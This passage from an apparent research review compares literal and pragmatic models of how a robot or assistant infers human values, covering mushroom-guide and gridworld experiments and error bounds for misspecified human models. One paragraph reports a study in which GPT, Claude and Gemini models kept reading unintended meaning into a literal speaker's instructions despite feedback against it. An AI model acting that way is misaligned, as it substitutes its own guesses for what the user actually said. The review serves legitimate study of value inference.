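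This greatly reduces the literal tourist's reward. The best possible instruction, to take the spotted green mushroom, earns a literal tourist only 0.75 at an average patch, and the guides named something else in 57% of their instructions. So the literal tourist can't have averaged more than about 0.61 on instructions.

Descriptions are a fairer test. A tourist who thought that guides picked a true description at random would form the same beliefs as the literal tourist, so for descriptions, the literal reading is equivalent to an inference from a simple model of the guide. The literal tourist's small lead over the latent-horizon listener on descriptions is therefore consistent with Milli and Dragan.

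Demonstrations also differ from messages because a person who is only doing the task, and not teaching, still shows what they value by choosing for their own benefit. A guide with no interest in the tourist would have no reason to speak. The closest equivalent to a literal person is therefore a guide who thinks only of the present patch, so the closest to Milli and Dragan's literal robot is the listener that assumes H = 1.

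The listener that assumed a horizon of H = 1 earned about 0.08 less per patch than the one that assumed H = 4, which counts against a cautious default, though not heavily. Both listeners assume that the guide is trying to help, and they differ only in how far ahead they assume the guide is planning. Averaged over the experiment's three horizons, assuming H = 4 misestimates the weight on the present patch by 0.33 and assuming H = 1 by 0.42, so the longer assumption was closer to the truth.

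The two studies also measured success differently. A gridworld robot scored only if it was right about all three colours. Suppose one robot gets all three right 70% of the time and all three wrong otherwise, while another has an independent 85% chance of being right about each. The second is right about all three only 61% of the time, but it would usually do better on a new board. Scoring the gridworld robots by the points they earned would make their results easier to compare with the mushroom rewards.

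The researchers also tuned their models differently. Milli and Dragan used settings that matched how people behaved. Sumers and colleagues chose β by how much reward their listeners earned from the guides' messages, which is closer to fitting the model for inference. But this difference can't explain why the literal listener came last, because the listeners that knew or inferred the horizon beat it at every β from 1 to 10.

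The pragmatic listeners also had the advantage of knowing the exact menu of 25 messages, which may matter more outside the experiment. What a listener can infer from a message depends on what else the speaker could have said. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work in which wrong assumptions about a person's options were sometimes catastrophic for inferring rewards. Ordinary conversation has no such menu, so the mushroom results probably overstate how much an assistant would gain from pragmatic reasoning.

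### People who expect to be understood

In the proof, the pedagogic person is addressing a literal robot. Someone who expects the listener to fill in gaps will leave things out, and the proof doesn't cover a literal robot learning from such a person.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) simulated language learners in a similar position. Learners that ignored pragmatics struggled with speakers who relied on it, while those that modelled the speaker were significantly more successful. But even sophisticated pragmatic listeners benefited from explicit, literal language when their vocabulary didn't perfectly match the speaker's.

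People have some reason to expect today's assistants to fill in gaps. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on instructions that left something unsaid. When the speaker relied on context, the models, given no examples or guidance, chose the interpretation that fitted the context 89% to 98% of the time. Another speaker meant only what she said. Even when feedback suggested that reading more into her words was probably a mistake, GPT still read more into them 79% of the time and Gemini 70%. Claude did so 92.4% of the time, the same rate as with the first speaker.

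These models therefore start from an assumption closer to the opposite of Milli and Dragan's default, and at least one kept that assumption despite evidence against it. But the test concerned missing details in an instruction, which a model could fill in correctly without treating the instruction as a lesson about the person's values.

### How errors about people become errors about values

The proof doesn't show how much damage a wrong model of people does. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm to a robot's inferences than the irrationality itself. In one example, set in a gridworld, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is too far ahead for them to take into account. A robot that mistakes this short horizon for a long one assumes the person considered both rewards, and concludes that the nearby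 one can't be much worse.

Hong and colleagues put a ceiling on this kind of error. If a person's discount factor is γ\* and the robot assumes γ̃, the gap between the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of possible actions and R_max is the largest reward. Under strong log-concavity, this gap also limits the expected error in the inferred reward. With five actions and a largest reward of 1, mistaking 0.49 for 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 0.4, while mistaking 0.89 for 0.9 gives about 9. The actual error may be far below the ceiling, but the guarantee is much weaker for people who plan far ahead.

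Hong and colleagues also tested real people by having ten volunteers play the spacecraft-landing game. The volunteers misjudged gravity, so many of their landers crashed. The robot had to infer where each landing pad was, and its inferences improved as the researchers blended more of the volunteers' actual behaviour into its model.

Hong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding that a better model of people didn't help. But Hong and colleagues moved their model steadily towards what people did, while Milli and Dragan mixed two idealised models, neither of which described the Show group well. A more accurate model is safer to rely on when it is based on observing the people concerned than when it combines two theories about them.

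Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They show that a robot can guarantee a small error in the reward it infers only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour, and they prove that the standard models of noisy choice don't meet this condition. One reason is that someone who very slightly prefers orange tiles to purple ones behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred ranking. The person loses little from this mistake, so a measure based on reward would treat it as a small error, but Skalse and Abate's measure of distance treats it as a large one.

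A robot can still rank behaviours correctly with the wrong β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person is twice as consistent as the robot assumes, the robot infers rewards twice as large, which leaves their order unchanged. This holds only if the larger rewards are within the range that the robot considers possible. The mushroom listener can't infer a larger reward for green, because green is already at the maximum.

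Most of this research also treats people's behaviour as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier work for this and studies people who are still learning. Someone who works with a robot for weeks will learn how it responds to them. Milli and Dragan suggest making use of this by building robots that are easier to teach, and they think simpler robots may be better for this. A person can learn what a robot that takes them literally misses and start to spell it out, but may find it harder to predict a robot that keeps guessing at their motives. The mushroom guides got no feedback, so they couldn't adapt like this.
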